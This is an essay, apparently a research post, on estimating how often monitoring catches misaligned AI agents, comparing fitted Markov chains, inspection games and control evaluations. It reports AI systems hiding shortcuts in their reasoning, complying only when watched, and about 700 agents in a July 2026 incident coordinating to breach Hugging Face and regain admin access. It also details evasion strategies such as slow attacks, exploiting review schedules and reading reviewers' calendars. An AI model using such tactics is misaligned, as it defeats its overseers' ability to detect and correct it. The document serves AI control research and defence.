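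|---|---|---|
| 20% | 119 steps | 12 |
| 15% | 410 steps | 20 |
| 11% | 8,700 steps | 87 |

An agent that needs 50 extra files to do harm would take about 500 steps at the 20% rate, and the monitor would probably catch it long before then. At the 11% rate it would take about 5,000 steps, which is less than the bound on the detection time, so the bound no longer guarantees that the monitor catches the agent first. A monitor could do better by checking which files the agent reads as well as how many.

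The theorem also assumes that the agent deviates in the same way throughout. Gauthier and colleagues leave agents that respond to detection for future work. The bound doesn't cover an agent that stops after a near miss and resumes a month later, or one whose normal behavior the operators can't describe precisely enough to assign probabilities to its actions.

### Measured rates do move

The adaptation discussed so far has been hypothetical, but there is evidence that training can change how visible misbehavior is. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the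 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

By these figures, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the beginning and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of training any released model.

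OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had similarly found earlier that strong training pressure against suspicious reasoning taught agents to hide their intent while they continued to exploit flaws in their tasks. However, *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes previous research as inconsistent on whether training makes written reasoning less useful to monitors.

A new model can also change the rates. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, describes monitoring of Astra's written reasoning as substantially less effective than it was for the earlier Sol. Detection rates measured on Sol would therefore be too high for Astra. A new model can also misbehave less often. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely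 to cheat on complex tasks. That would mean fewer attempts, but not necessarily a higher catch probability.

### Agents that behave when watched

Red-team data have a further weakness if the agent can tell it is being watched. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model Kimi K2.6 to care about helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as a means to that end. They also taught it how oversight works, but never showed it an example of behaving differently when unobserved. They then trained it on three tasks in which a company rule made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The reward depended on the quality of the work and on following the rule, and every training run was monitored.

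Before this last stage, the model followed the rule more often when monitored than when not, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. The reward could not prevent this, because an agent that always complies and one that complies only when watched behave identically on monitored runs.

The researchers built the model for this experiment and gave it a benign aim. After the same training, a control model without the implanted values showed no such gap in two of the three tasks. The result replicated fully on one other open model and partly on a second, but not on the Nemotron models. It shows that no number of monitored runs can rule out agents like this, but not that ordinary training produces them.

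The catch probability depends on which sessions the agent chooses for its attempts. Suppose the monitoring covers 90% of sessions and catches 73.3% of the attempts in them. If the agent spreads its attempts evenly, the operators catch 66.0% of all attempts. If the agent can partly tell the sessions apart, and is ten times as likely to make an attempt in an unwatched session as in a watched one, they catch only 34.7%. The chain for watched sessions would be correct in both cases.

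Agents may also notice that a session is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found in all of them a signal that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the signal identifies the test more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had noticed, and the signal barely predicted which answers did. If an agent never mentions being tested, evaluators therefore can't assume it took the test for real work. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

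The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test behave differently because of it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when tempted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other experiments. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, the effect differed in size and direction from model to model. In a third, the effect on the answers of open reasoning models was small at most.

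Any correction factor for test awareness would currently be a guess. Evaluators can, however, run the same attack scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and fit a separate chain to each set of runs. A difference between the chains would show that the agent's behavior depends on those signs. If the chains don't differ, the agent may behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, or it may have recognized both versions as tests.

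### How far better tests close the gap

A modeller would naturally reply that none of this rules out a Markov model. If the agent can work slowly, the evaluators should add its pace to the state and find a red team that works slowly too. In the example, making both changes closes the gap completely, and we can tell how much each contributes.

If the red team only works fast, adding the pace to the state leaves the estimate at 73.3%. If the team works slowly in both stages in half of its runs, a chain without the pace gives 65.8%, the average of the two strategies. Adding the pace then separates them and gives 58.3% for the slow one. The stronger red team therefore accounts for the first half of the 15-point gap and the richer state for the second, but the richer state helps only once the team has tried the slow strategy. The team also has to try it often, because if only six of the 60 runs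 are slow, the interval for their catch rate will be about 60 percentage points wide.

The reply is much weaker against options that nobody has thought of. A team that has missed the even slower way to execute will report 58.3% when the true figure is 44.4%, and it won't be able to tell from its data. If the team tries 60 independent strategies and none beats its best one, then by the rule of three, probably at most about 5% of the strategies it tends to come up with are better. But an agent that searches differently, or for longer, may easily find the others.

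Searching harder can also cause the opposite error, making the monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a red team tries ten strategies with 20 runs each, and the monitor's true catch rate is 73.3% against all of them. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 58% on average. Evaluators who report that figure would conclude that the agent can lower the catch rate by 15 percentage points by choosing its strategy well, when its choice makes no difference. They need to test the strategy with the lowest measured rate again on fresh runs and estimate its catch rate from those runs alone.

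The AI research group EleutherAI models the race between detecting misbehavior and evading detection. Its model predicts that auditors who re-examine an old AI model with newer methods will find more misbehavior than the original audit did, and EleutherAI finds support for this in the documents Anthropic publishes about its models. The original audits must then have missed something, but this doesn't show how much the newer ones still miss. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and audits for such comparisons, and tracking whether new methods stop finding new problems.

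Evaluators could do the same with a catch probability by having several red teams attack one monitor in turn, each knowing what the earlier teams tried. If the worst-case catch probability falls from 73% to 67% and then to 58%, the next team may well lower it further. Evaluators can be more confident in the estimate once several capable teams in a row have failed to lower it, at least for agents no more capable than those teams.

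## Comparison with game-theoretic evaluation

The worst-case calculation in the previous section lets the agent choose its route but keeps the monitoring fixed. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, the operators choose too. They look for the monitoring plan that does best against the agent's best reply to it. The resulting catch probability holds whatever the agent does within the rules of the game, whereas a fitted chain gives an average over what past agents did. In a *control evaluation*, a red team approximates the agent's best reply by experiment, playing the untrusted agent and searching for the most harmful attack.

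### Ten sessions and three reviews

Inspection games date from the Cold War, when the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied how an inspector with a limited number of visits could catch a country breaking an arms treaty. The standard modern treatment of Dresher's problem is von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016).

Operators face the same problem if they have only enough staff to watch three of an agent's next ten sessions. Suppose the agent will make exactly one harmful attempt, in a session of its choice, and reviewers will catch it if and only if they are watching that session. After each session, the agent finds out whether anyone was watching.

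The reviewers could watch the first three of the ten sessions, or three chosen uniformly at random. If a red team times its attempts at random, the reviewers catch 30% of them under either schedule.

Under the fixed schedule, an agent that counts reviews waits until it has seen three and attacks in session 4, so the reviewers never catch it. The same plan fails 30% of the time under the random schedule, when the third review falls on session 10.

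No plan improves the agent's odds against the random schedule. At any point before the attempt, the next session and session 10 are equally likely to be reviewed, so striking in the next session carries the same risk as waiting for session 10. Every plan therefore has the same catch probability as always striking in session 10, which is 3/10. The operators can't guarantee more than 30%, because an agent that picks its session at random has a 70% chance of avoiding any three reviews. Game theorists call a figure that each side can secure in this way the *value* of the game.

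A chain fitted to the red team's randomly timed attempts would not reveal the difference between the schedules. From the state "attempt under way", it would give a 30% chance of a stop and a 70% chance of harm for both schedules, however many runs the evaluators collected.

Adding the session number to the state would reveal the fixed schedule, because the chance of a catch would be 100% in the first three sessions and zero afterwards. But some predictable schedules would still look random. Suppose the reviewers watch three sessions in a row from a random starting point, wrapping around so that a block starting at session 9 covers sessions 9, 10 and 1. They watch each session with probability 30%, as in the random schedule. However, an agent can wait to strike until an unwatched session has followed a watched one, or until session 10 if that comes first. The reviewers catch this agent only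 when they watch sessions 8, 9 and 10, which is 10% of the time. To capture this in a chain, evaluators would also have to include in the state which earlier sessions the reviewers had watched.

The 30% assumes that reviewers catch every attempt in the sessions they watch. If they catch 73.3% of them, as in the two-stage example, the random schedule guarantees 22%, provided the agent can't lower the reviewers' catch rate.

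### Penalties and advance commitment

In the more general game that von Stengel solves, the agent can also stay honest, and it may make several attempts. There are $n$ sessions, $m$ reviews and up to $k$ attempts. The $i$th successful attempt is worth $r_i$ to the agent. A catch on that attempt costs the agent $b\,r_i$ instead and ends the game. Whatever the agent gains, the operators lose, so the value of the game to the operators is negative:

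$$v=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\binom{n-i}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}}$$

For a single attempt worth 1, with ten sessions and three reviews, the numerator is $\binom{9}{3}=84$. Without a penalty, the denominator reduces to its last term, $\binom{10}{3}=120$. The agent's expected gain is 84/120, or 0.70, which matches the 70% chance of harm above.

A penalty changes the best schedule as well as the value:

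| Penalty for a caught attempt | Chance of a review in session 1 | Chance of a review in session 10 | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.70 |
| Equal to the reward | 26.1% | 52.3% | 0.48 |
| Nine times the reward | 9.6% | 95.9% | 0.04 |

An agent deterred by the penalty can stay honest while reviews remain and misbehave only once they run out. The operators' best response is to save reviews for the later sessions.

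Operators do better still if they can commit to the schedule in advance, as Michael Maschler first showed for a single attempt. They announce the probability of a review and make each decision with a random device that the agent can verify. They choose the probabilities so that the agent has nothing to gain from an attempt while reviews remain, and it stays honest until the reviews run out. Its expected gain is the same as before, but the operators no longer incur losses from attempts that they catch. If they regard a caught attempt as half as bad as a successful one, and the penalty equals the reward, commitment reduces their expected loss from 0.84 to 0.48. The commitment has to be binding, because operators who expect an honest session will be tempted to save the review.

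The best schedule also doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent plans or has already made, as long as the penalty stays in proportion to the reward. This is useful because reviewers don't know what happened in sessions they didn't watch. An agent that plans three attempts, each worth 1, and faces no penalty will get away with 1.46 of them on average.

The penalty is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much an AI agent would mind being shut down or retrained, if it minds at all. In this example, it is safer to assume that it does. If the operators plan for a penalty equal to the reward and the agent turns out not to care, it can strike in the first session and do harm with probability 73.9%, compared with 70% under the purely random schedule. If they plan for no penalty and the agent does care, it waits out the reviews and does harm with probability 70%, when a committed schedule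 could have reduced this to about 48%.

In some games, higher penalties don't reduce violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) recounts an argument by George Tsebelis that a larger penalty leads to less law enforcement and leaves the crime rate unchanged. The argument concerns an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. If inspections are costly, offenders at equilibrium commit crimes just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. The crime rate then depends on the inspector's payoffs, and the penalty affects only how often the inspector inspects.

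In the basic game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, however, the inspector collects the fine. Let $c$ be the cost of an inspection, $\lambda$ the chance that it catches a violation, $l$ the profit from an uncaught violation and $f$ the fine. At equilibrium, the probability of a violation is $c/(\lambda(l+f))$ and the probability of an inspection is $l/(\lambda(l+f))$. A larger fine reduces both probabilities. So the effect of a penalty on crime depends on who receives the money, which a modeller could easily overlook.

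### Games on a computer network

A *stochastic game* extends the Markov decision process to two players. Each player chooses an action in each state, and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. If both players follow fixed strategies, the result is an ordinary Markov chain.

Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, model an attacker and an administrator on a network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. Their model includes 18 of the network's approximately four billion possible states. They measure payoffs mainly in minutes of recovery work. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting a hacked web service takes 10 minutes, so the administrator loses 10 points. The attacker gains 999 points for stealing important data.

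In the equilibrium they found, an attacker who has broken into the web service defaces the website with probability 0.33, installs a program that captures passwords with probability 0.10, and otherwise does nothing. The captured passwords could lead to the valuable data, but collecting them gives the administrator time to notice. The administrator removes the compromised account with probability 0.67 and installs a detector with probability 0.19. The attacker's expected reward is 210 when the network operates normally, 716 once the password program is running, and 1,066 after the attacker breaks into the file server.

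These figures show an administrator which states are most dangerous, but they do not give the probability of catching an attacker. Lye and Wing set the transition probabilities by intuition. The two players' payoffs are not exact opposites, so the game may have several equilibria. An administrator who prepares for one equilibrium has no guarantee against an attacker who follows another.

In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, Khakpour and Parker compute a quantity much closer to a guaranteed catch probability. They generate the possible attacks automatically from a description of the network and its known vulnerabilities. A program then finds the highest blocking probability that the defender can guarantee, whatever the attacker does.

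In the main example, an attacker tries to put a database server out of action. The guaranteed probability is 31% if the defender can react to two types of attacker action, 67% with four types and 68% with six. The last two types add almost nothing to the guarantee, but for a tax system built on this network, they reduce the lowest combined cost of damage and countermeasures from 277 units to 205.

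The method handles actions the defender can't see by merging them with the next visible step. But it assumes the defender sees visible actions immediately, so it leaves out the delay between an attack and its detection. The success probabilities come from public vulnerability scores and expert judgment. Even with these simplifications, Khakpour and Parker found that the number of states became unmanageable for large networks with many possible defences.

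### Putting a game's solution into a chain

A game can also supply the part of a Markov model that is hardest to measure, the attacker's choices. Sallhammar, Helvik and Knapskog, in *Towards a Stochastic Model for Integrated Security and Dependability Evaluation*, multiply the rate at which an attack would succeed by the probability that the attacker chooses it:

$$q_{ij}=\pi_i(a)\,\lambda_{ij}(a)$$

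Here $\lambda_{ij}(a)$ is the rate at which action $a$ would move the system from state $i$ to state $j$ if the attacker pursued that action, and $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that the attacker pursues $a$ in state $i$. Their product $q_{ij}$ is used in the chain like any other transition rate.

The choice probabilities come from a game between the attacker and the system. In its simplest form, the attacker's payoff is 1 for an undetected attack and $-B$ for a detected one. Giving up has a payoff of $-C$ if the attack would have gone undetected, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who doesn't know the chance of detection can protect against the worst case by attacking with probability $C/(1+B+C)$. If $B$ is 2 and $C$ is 3, this probability is 50%. Raising $B$ to 10 lowers it to 21%, while raising $C$ to 10 instead increases it to 77%. Sallhammar and colleagues find that $C$ has the strongest influence,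 although it is a mental factor that administrators can do little about.

Their worked example is a server that translates Internet names into addresses. The server is sometimes vulnerable, and an attacker may then break in and shut it down. With illustrative payoffs, the attacker tries to break in with probability 0.568 and, once inside, tries to shut the server down with probability 0.625. An attacker who always tried to break in would succeed at a rate of 1/3 per hour, so the chain uses 0.568/3, or 0.19 per hour. The mean time to the first failure from any cause is 101.6 hours.

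This mean time to failure depends very little on the game, because ordinary hardware and software faults cause about seven in eight of the first failures. With the same rates, it would be 116.1 hours with no attacks and 99.2 hours with an attacker who acts at every opportunity. The attacker's choices have more effect on whether the administrator removes an attacker who is already inside before the server fails. The administrator does so in 35% of cases under the game's solution, but in only 25% if the attacker always acts.

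The hybrid therefore predicts outcomes for one kind of attacker, and the worst case can be considerably worse. The attacker in the game holds back to limit its own losses rather than trying to do as much damage as possible. Sallhammar and colleagues also note that their solution doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the detection probabilities, because that attacker can choose the action with the highest expected reward.

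*Building a Stochastic Model for Security and Trust Assessment Evaluation*, a shorter account by Sallhammar, Knapskog and Helvik, adds that the game produces a Markov chain only if attackers, users and administrators don't change their behaviour over time. The researchers had not yet validated the method against real attacks.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued over whether to assign probabilities to an adversary's choices. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers had developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. Its simplest form multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the resulting harm.

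In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security asked outside experts to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the assessment modelled terrorists' behaviour. The department (2008) promised to adopt every recommendation it considered credible, substantiated and actionable.

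The best argument for assigning probabilities is that governments have to divide a limited budget between different threats. Anyone who spends more on port security than on vaccines is making a judgment about which attack is more likely or more harmful, and a stated probability lets others examine that judgment. Red teaming alone isn't enough because, as the National Academies point out in the 2008 report, it reveals vulnerabilities but doesn't directly support decisions about which defences to fund.

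A long tradition in decision theory holds that people can assign a probability to any uncertain event, including an attacker's decision, by asking what bets they would accept on it. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks by arguing that these probabilities depend on the analyst's knowledge in the same way as probabilities of natural hazards.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists can respond to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attackers learn the ranking. The attackers avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because these seem unlikely to work. They therefore carry out the attack ranked third, whatever ranking the experts produce.

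Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also do their own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defenders can concentrate on one target, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or split their budget, which reduces the deaths at either target to 200,000. The expected number of deaths depends on what the attackers can find out beforehand:

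| Defence | Attackers can't investigate | They can learn whether B will work | They can learn this for both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who knows only the two success rates would predict attack B and concentrate the defence against it. This is right if the attackers know no more than the analyst. But if they can discover that B will fail, they will switch to A, and the split defence is better.

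Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, which chooses the defence whose expected loss is lowest in the worst of the situations considered. Here that is the split defence. The best objection, also from the table, is that splitting the budget doubles the expected number of deaths if the attackers can't investigate, so it matters how likely they are to do so. A defender who refuses to estimate this may accept a higher expected number of deaths to guard against research that never happens.

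Defenders can also draw the wrong conclusion from past attacks. In a third example, attack B works about twice as well as attack A for both groups of attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10% and 5%. Yet A has the higher overall success rate, 46% compared with 11% for B, only because elite attackers nearly always chose A. If the defenders strengthen their protection against A and the attackers move to B, more attacks will succeed.

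Ezell answered that his group had already acknowledged these limits, according to Brown and Cox's (2011) reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Brown and Cox also argue there that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things that the analysts don't.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares methods by applying them to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Some of the methods treat the terrorists' decisions as uncertainties for the defender, and others treat them as choices. The methods differ significantly in their assumptions and results. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell argues that treating an adversary's decisions like random hazards can change the ranking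 of risks and may underestimate them.

*Adversarial risk analysis* is a compromise in which the defender models the attacker's decision but allows for uncertainty about the attacker's aims and knowledge. This produces a probability for each attack without assuming that both sides know the same game. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, applies the method to counterterrorism.

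For monitoring AI agents, the dispute is a reason to prefer a Markov decision process to a fitted chain. Evaluators can measure how often a monitor notices a particular action, much as engineers measure how often a machine fails. But the agent chooses its actions, as a terrorist chooses a target, and a Markov decision process doesn't fix the probabilities of those choices in advance.

### What the games assume

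The random schedule is guaranteed to catch 30% of attempts, regardless of whether or how well the agent plans. The agent's rationality does matter when operators use a game to predict its behaviour, for example to argue that a penalty will deter it. People often don't calculate their best strategy, and Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a version in which individuals copy others who seem to be doing better. It is an open question whether an AI agent would respond to a penalty in either of these ways.

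Guarantees depend on which actions the game allows the agent. In the inspection game, the agent has to strike within ten sessions. If it can wait for an eleventh and the reviews stop after the tenth, the reviewers will never catch it. They will also never catch an agent that can read their calendar, since it can choose a session they don't plan to watch. Operators who adopt a random schedule therefore have to store the drawn schedule where the agent can't access it.

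The table compares the main methods, including assigned probabilities:

| Method | Question | Inputs | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted absorbing chain | How often does monitoring stop agents that behave like those in the tests? | Labelled red-team runs | Catch probability with a statistical interval | Too optimistic if the agent in use chooses a different route |
| Inspection or security game | What can the operators guarantee against the best reply? | Possible actions, success and detection rates, payoffs | A strategy for each side and the value of the game | Missing actions make the guarantee too strong, and wrong payoffs distort the predicted behaviour |
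| Game-to-chain hybrid | How well does the system withstand an attacker with given motives? | Transition rates and the attacker's rewards and penalties | Time to failure or catch probability | Readers mistake assumed motives for measured rates |
| Control evaluation | How much harm can a skilled red team do under this monitoring? | A red team, a test environment and time to search | The worst result found | Too optimistic if the team misses the best attack |
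| Assigned attack probabilities | Which threats deserve the most resources, given what analysts know? | Expert judgment and past attacks | Expected loss from each threat | Attackers know something the analysts don't, or respond to the estimate |

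## From one run to many, and how to report the estimate

A catch probability describes a single attempt, but operators may start thousands of runs a week, often as copies of one model. Let $p$ be the catch probability and $a$ the chance that a run contains an attempt at harm. Each run then ends in harm with probability $a(1-p)$, and for $N$ independent runs

$$\text{expected harms}=N\,a\,(1-p),\qquad P(\text{at least one harm})=1-\big(1-a(1-p)\big)^N$$

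Suppose instead that the operators shut down every copy for good after the first catch, and that attempts come one after another. A first harm then happens only if the monitor misses the first attempt, a second only if it misses the first two, and so on. If attempts keep coming until one is caught,

$$\text{expected harms}=(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1-p}{p},\qquad P(\text{at least one harm})=1-p$$

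Suppose there are 1,000 runs a week, 1% of them contain an attempt, and monitoring catches an attempt with probability 73.3%, as in the two-stage example. There are then ten attempts a week on average.

| | Only the caught run stops | Everything stops after the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms in a week | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| At least one harm | 93.1% | 26.7% |
| Three or more harms | 49.8% | 1.9% |

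With ten times as many runs, the expected number of harms in the first column would rise to 26.7, while the second column would hardly change.

These figures assume that the agent is misaligned. If the operators put the chance of that at 10%, the expected number of harms without a general shutdown falls to 0.27 a week. Copies of one model are probably all misaligned or all not, so the chance of at least one harm is 10% of 93.1%, or 9.3%. Including the 10% in $a$ would instead give 23.4%, because it treats each run as independently misaligned or not. A shared cause leaves the expected number of harms the same but concentrates them in fewer weeks, with more harms in each.

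### Copies that attack at the same time

The shutdown formula assumes that each attempt ends before the next begins. Suppose instead that ten copies start the two-stage attack together and the monitor has an independent chance of catching each one. If each catch stops only one copy, the chance of at least one harm is 95.5%. If the first catch stops all ten by the end of that step, the chance is 15.0%, because the monitor has a 65% chance of catching at least one copy in the first step, before any can do harm.

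If the operators need two more steps to stop the other nine copies, the chance of at least one harm rises from 15.0% to 66.0%. That delay removes most of the advantage of having ten chances to notice the attack.

The advantage also disappears if the copies share a blind spot. If the monitor catches either all ten or none, the chance of at least one harm is 26.7% under any of these policies, and when it happens there are ten harms instead of one.

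### Agents that are harder to catch than average

Suppose the monitor catches half of all agents with probability 0.95 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.50. The average is 0.725. If attempts were independent, three undetected harms in a row would have probability $0.275^3$, or 0.021. But an agent that is hard to catch once is hard to catch again, so the correct calculation averages over the two kinds of agent:

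$$\tfrac12(0.05)^3+\tfrac12(0.50)^3=0.063$$

That is three times as likely. The 0.021 would be right only if each attempt came from a freshly drawn agent.

After one undetected harm, the chance that the agent belongs to the harder half rises from 50% to 91%, and the chance of catching its next attempt falls from 72.5% to 54.1%. A general shutdown after the first catch also helps less than the average suggests, because the expected number of harms before that catch is 0.53, compared with 0.38 for a uniform population with the same average.

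Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, laid the groundwork for this kind of calculation when they studied programs written separately to do the same job. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their main idea: some inputs are harder than others, so the programs tend to fail together, and the size of the effect depends on a variance. For two attempts by the same agent, with $q$ as the chance of a miss,

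$$P(\text{both missed})=\bar q^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the agents. In the example, the sum is 0.076 + 0.051, or 12.6%. A variance can't be negative, so differences between agents can only make repeated misses more likely than the average implies.

Published tools for agent reliability often leave this out. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that its measures of repeated success assume independent, identically distributed trials. For the mixed population, that assumption gives a 38.1% chance of catching all three of three attempts, but the actual chance is 49.1%. Assuming independence also underestimates the chance of missing all three.

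If monitoring has a 73.3% chance of catching each of four attempts, the chance that it catches all four could be anything from zero to 73.3%, depending on how the outcomes are related.

### Rare kinds of run

A small test may include none of the runs in which monitoring is weakest. If the monitor cannot detect the attack in 0.5% of scenarios, a sample of 60 will include none of those scenarios about 74% of the time, while a thousand attempts would include about five.

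Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a similar problem for single answers from a language model. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries to a much larger number of queries. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to the other 70%.

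Evaluators could repeat each attack scenario many times and extrapolate from the scenarios with the lowest catch rates. This would take a lot of compute for agents, because their runs are long. It also works only if the scenarios in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and an agent that looks for weak spots would change that distribution.

### How often copies fail together

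*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task when one hands its work to the other. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, both did. Some of these shared failures could come from the handoff, since bad work from one agent may cause the other to fail. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the correlation between their failures, so sharing a model seems to matter too. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

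Different models can still share weaknesses. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write the same missile-launch program using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

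Combining the programs still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Adding a second monitor will probably also reduce misses, but by less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the OpenAI incident, agents in separate runs influenced one another directly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up in a shared software repository, and about 700 joined the attack.

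These agents had a lot in common. About 95% were copies of one model, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat. They also shared what they found. On July 11, one agent discovered how to read files from a Hugging Face server. Once the method was confirmed, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

In terms of the two-stage example, one agent's success moved hundreds of others from preparation to execution. A chain for a single run can't represent this unless its state includes what other runs have made available. Repeated tests of one isolated agent wouldn't reveal it either, so evaluators also need tests in which many copies share the same infrastructure.

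The detection record is just as hard to reconcile with independence. With an independent 1% chance of catching each of the 700 agents, OpenAI's monitoring would have missed them all in fewer than one in a thousand such attacks. Yet the alert that led to their discovery came six days after the attack ended. Either the chance of a catch was close to zero for every agent or the misses had a common cause. In both cases, an operator who compounded an average catch rate over 700 runs would have badly overestimated the chance of catching any of them.

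METR did not assess how well the safeguards worked, so its report can't be used to estimate a catch probability. It does show that a monitor would have had about 54 hours between the appearance of the main message board, late on July 8, and the first breach of Hugging Face. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. An evaluator should treat those runs as censored rather than caught.

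Dependence can also help defenders, because a coordinated attack leaves related traces in many places. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion by correlating signals from its security systems. A monitor that reads each run separately would miss such connections.

A general shutdown took OpenAI much longer than the formulas assume. OpenAI began containment on July 20, reported the model family shut down by July 23, and then found and stopped one more version on July 29. Stopping the runs would not have been enough, because on July 19 agents using a different model had found key material and code left by earlier runs and used them to regain administrator access.

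### What a usable report states

Readers can't interpret a catch probability without knowing how the evaluators obtained it. The table lists the information they need, with entries from the two-stage example except for the false-alarm figure, which is a new invented number.

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent has started on a harmful course |
| Horizon | Each run continues until a stop or the harm |
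| Who played the agent | One red team, always working fast to steal a database |
| Interval | 61% to 83%, from 60 runs |
| Tests of fit | The next move during execution depends on the previous state; allowing for this leaves the catch probability unchanged |
| Worst-case bound | 58.3% if the agent can also work slowly |
| False-alarm rate | 12 of 200 honest runs, or 6% |

If several runs use the same attack script, the interval should account for that. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents handle faulty tools, does this for its 24 repeated tasks.

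The same study shows why a detection rate needs a baseline. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nobody had introduced a fault and the tool call had succeeded. Some of these reports were correct, because the test environment produced errors of its own. A monitor's flags on honest runs may also be correct, so someone has to check a sample of them before calling them false alarms.

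The false-alarm rate also determines whether a general shutdown is practical. In the worked case, a 6% rate would produce about 59 false alarms a week alongside seven real catches. If every alarm triggered a general shutdown, the operators would shut everything down several times a day. If they investigated first, the agents would have more time to do harm.

### Two statements of the same result

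A good statement of the result might read:

> In 60 test runs, a red team working fast tried to steal a database. The monitor stopped 44 runs before the theft (73%, 95% interval 61% to 83%). Runs had no step limit. The two-stage model failed a test of its memory assumption, but a corrected model gave the same catch probability. An agent that can also work slowly could lower that probability to 58%, based on assumed detection rates for slow work. The monitor also flagged 12 of 200 honest runs. The tests did not measure how often agents attempt theft or what happens when several attack together.

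A misleading statement of the same result would be:

> Monitoring stops 73.3% of attacks by misaligned AI agents.

The short version gives the same number but applies it to all attacks by all misaligned agents, although it comes from one red team's database thefts. The decimal place suggests a precision that 60 runs can't provide. A reader would also have no reason to suspect that the agent could do better by slowing down, and might multiply the miss rate over several attempts as if they were independent.

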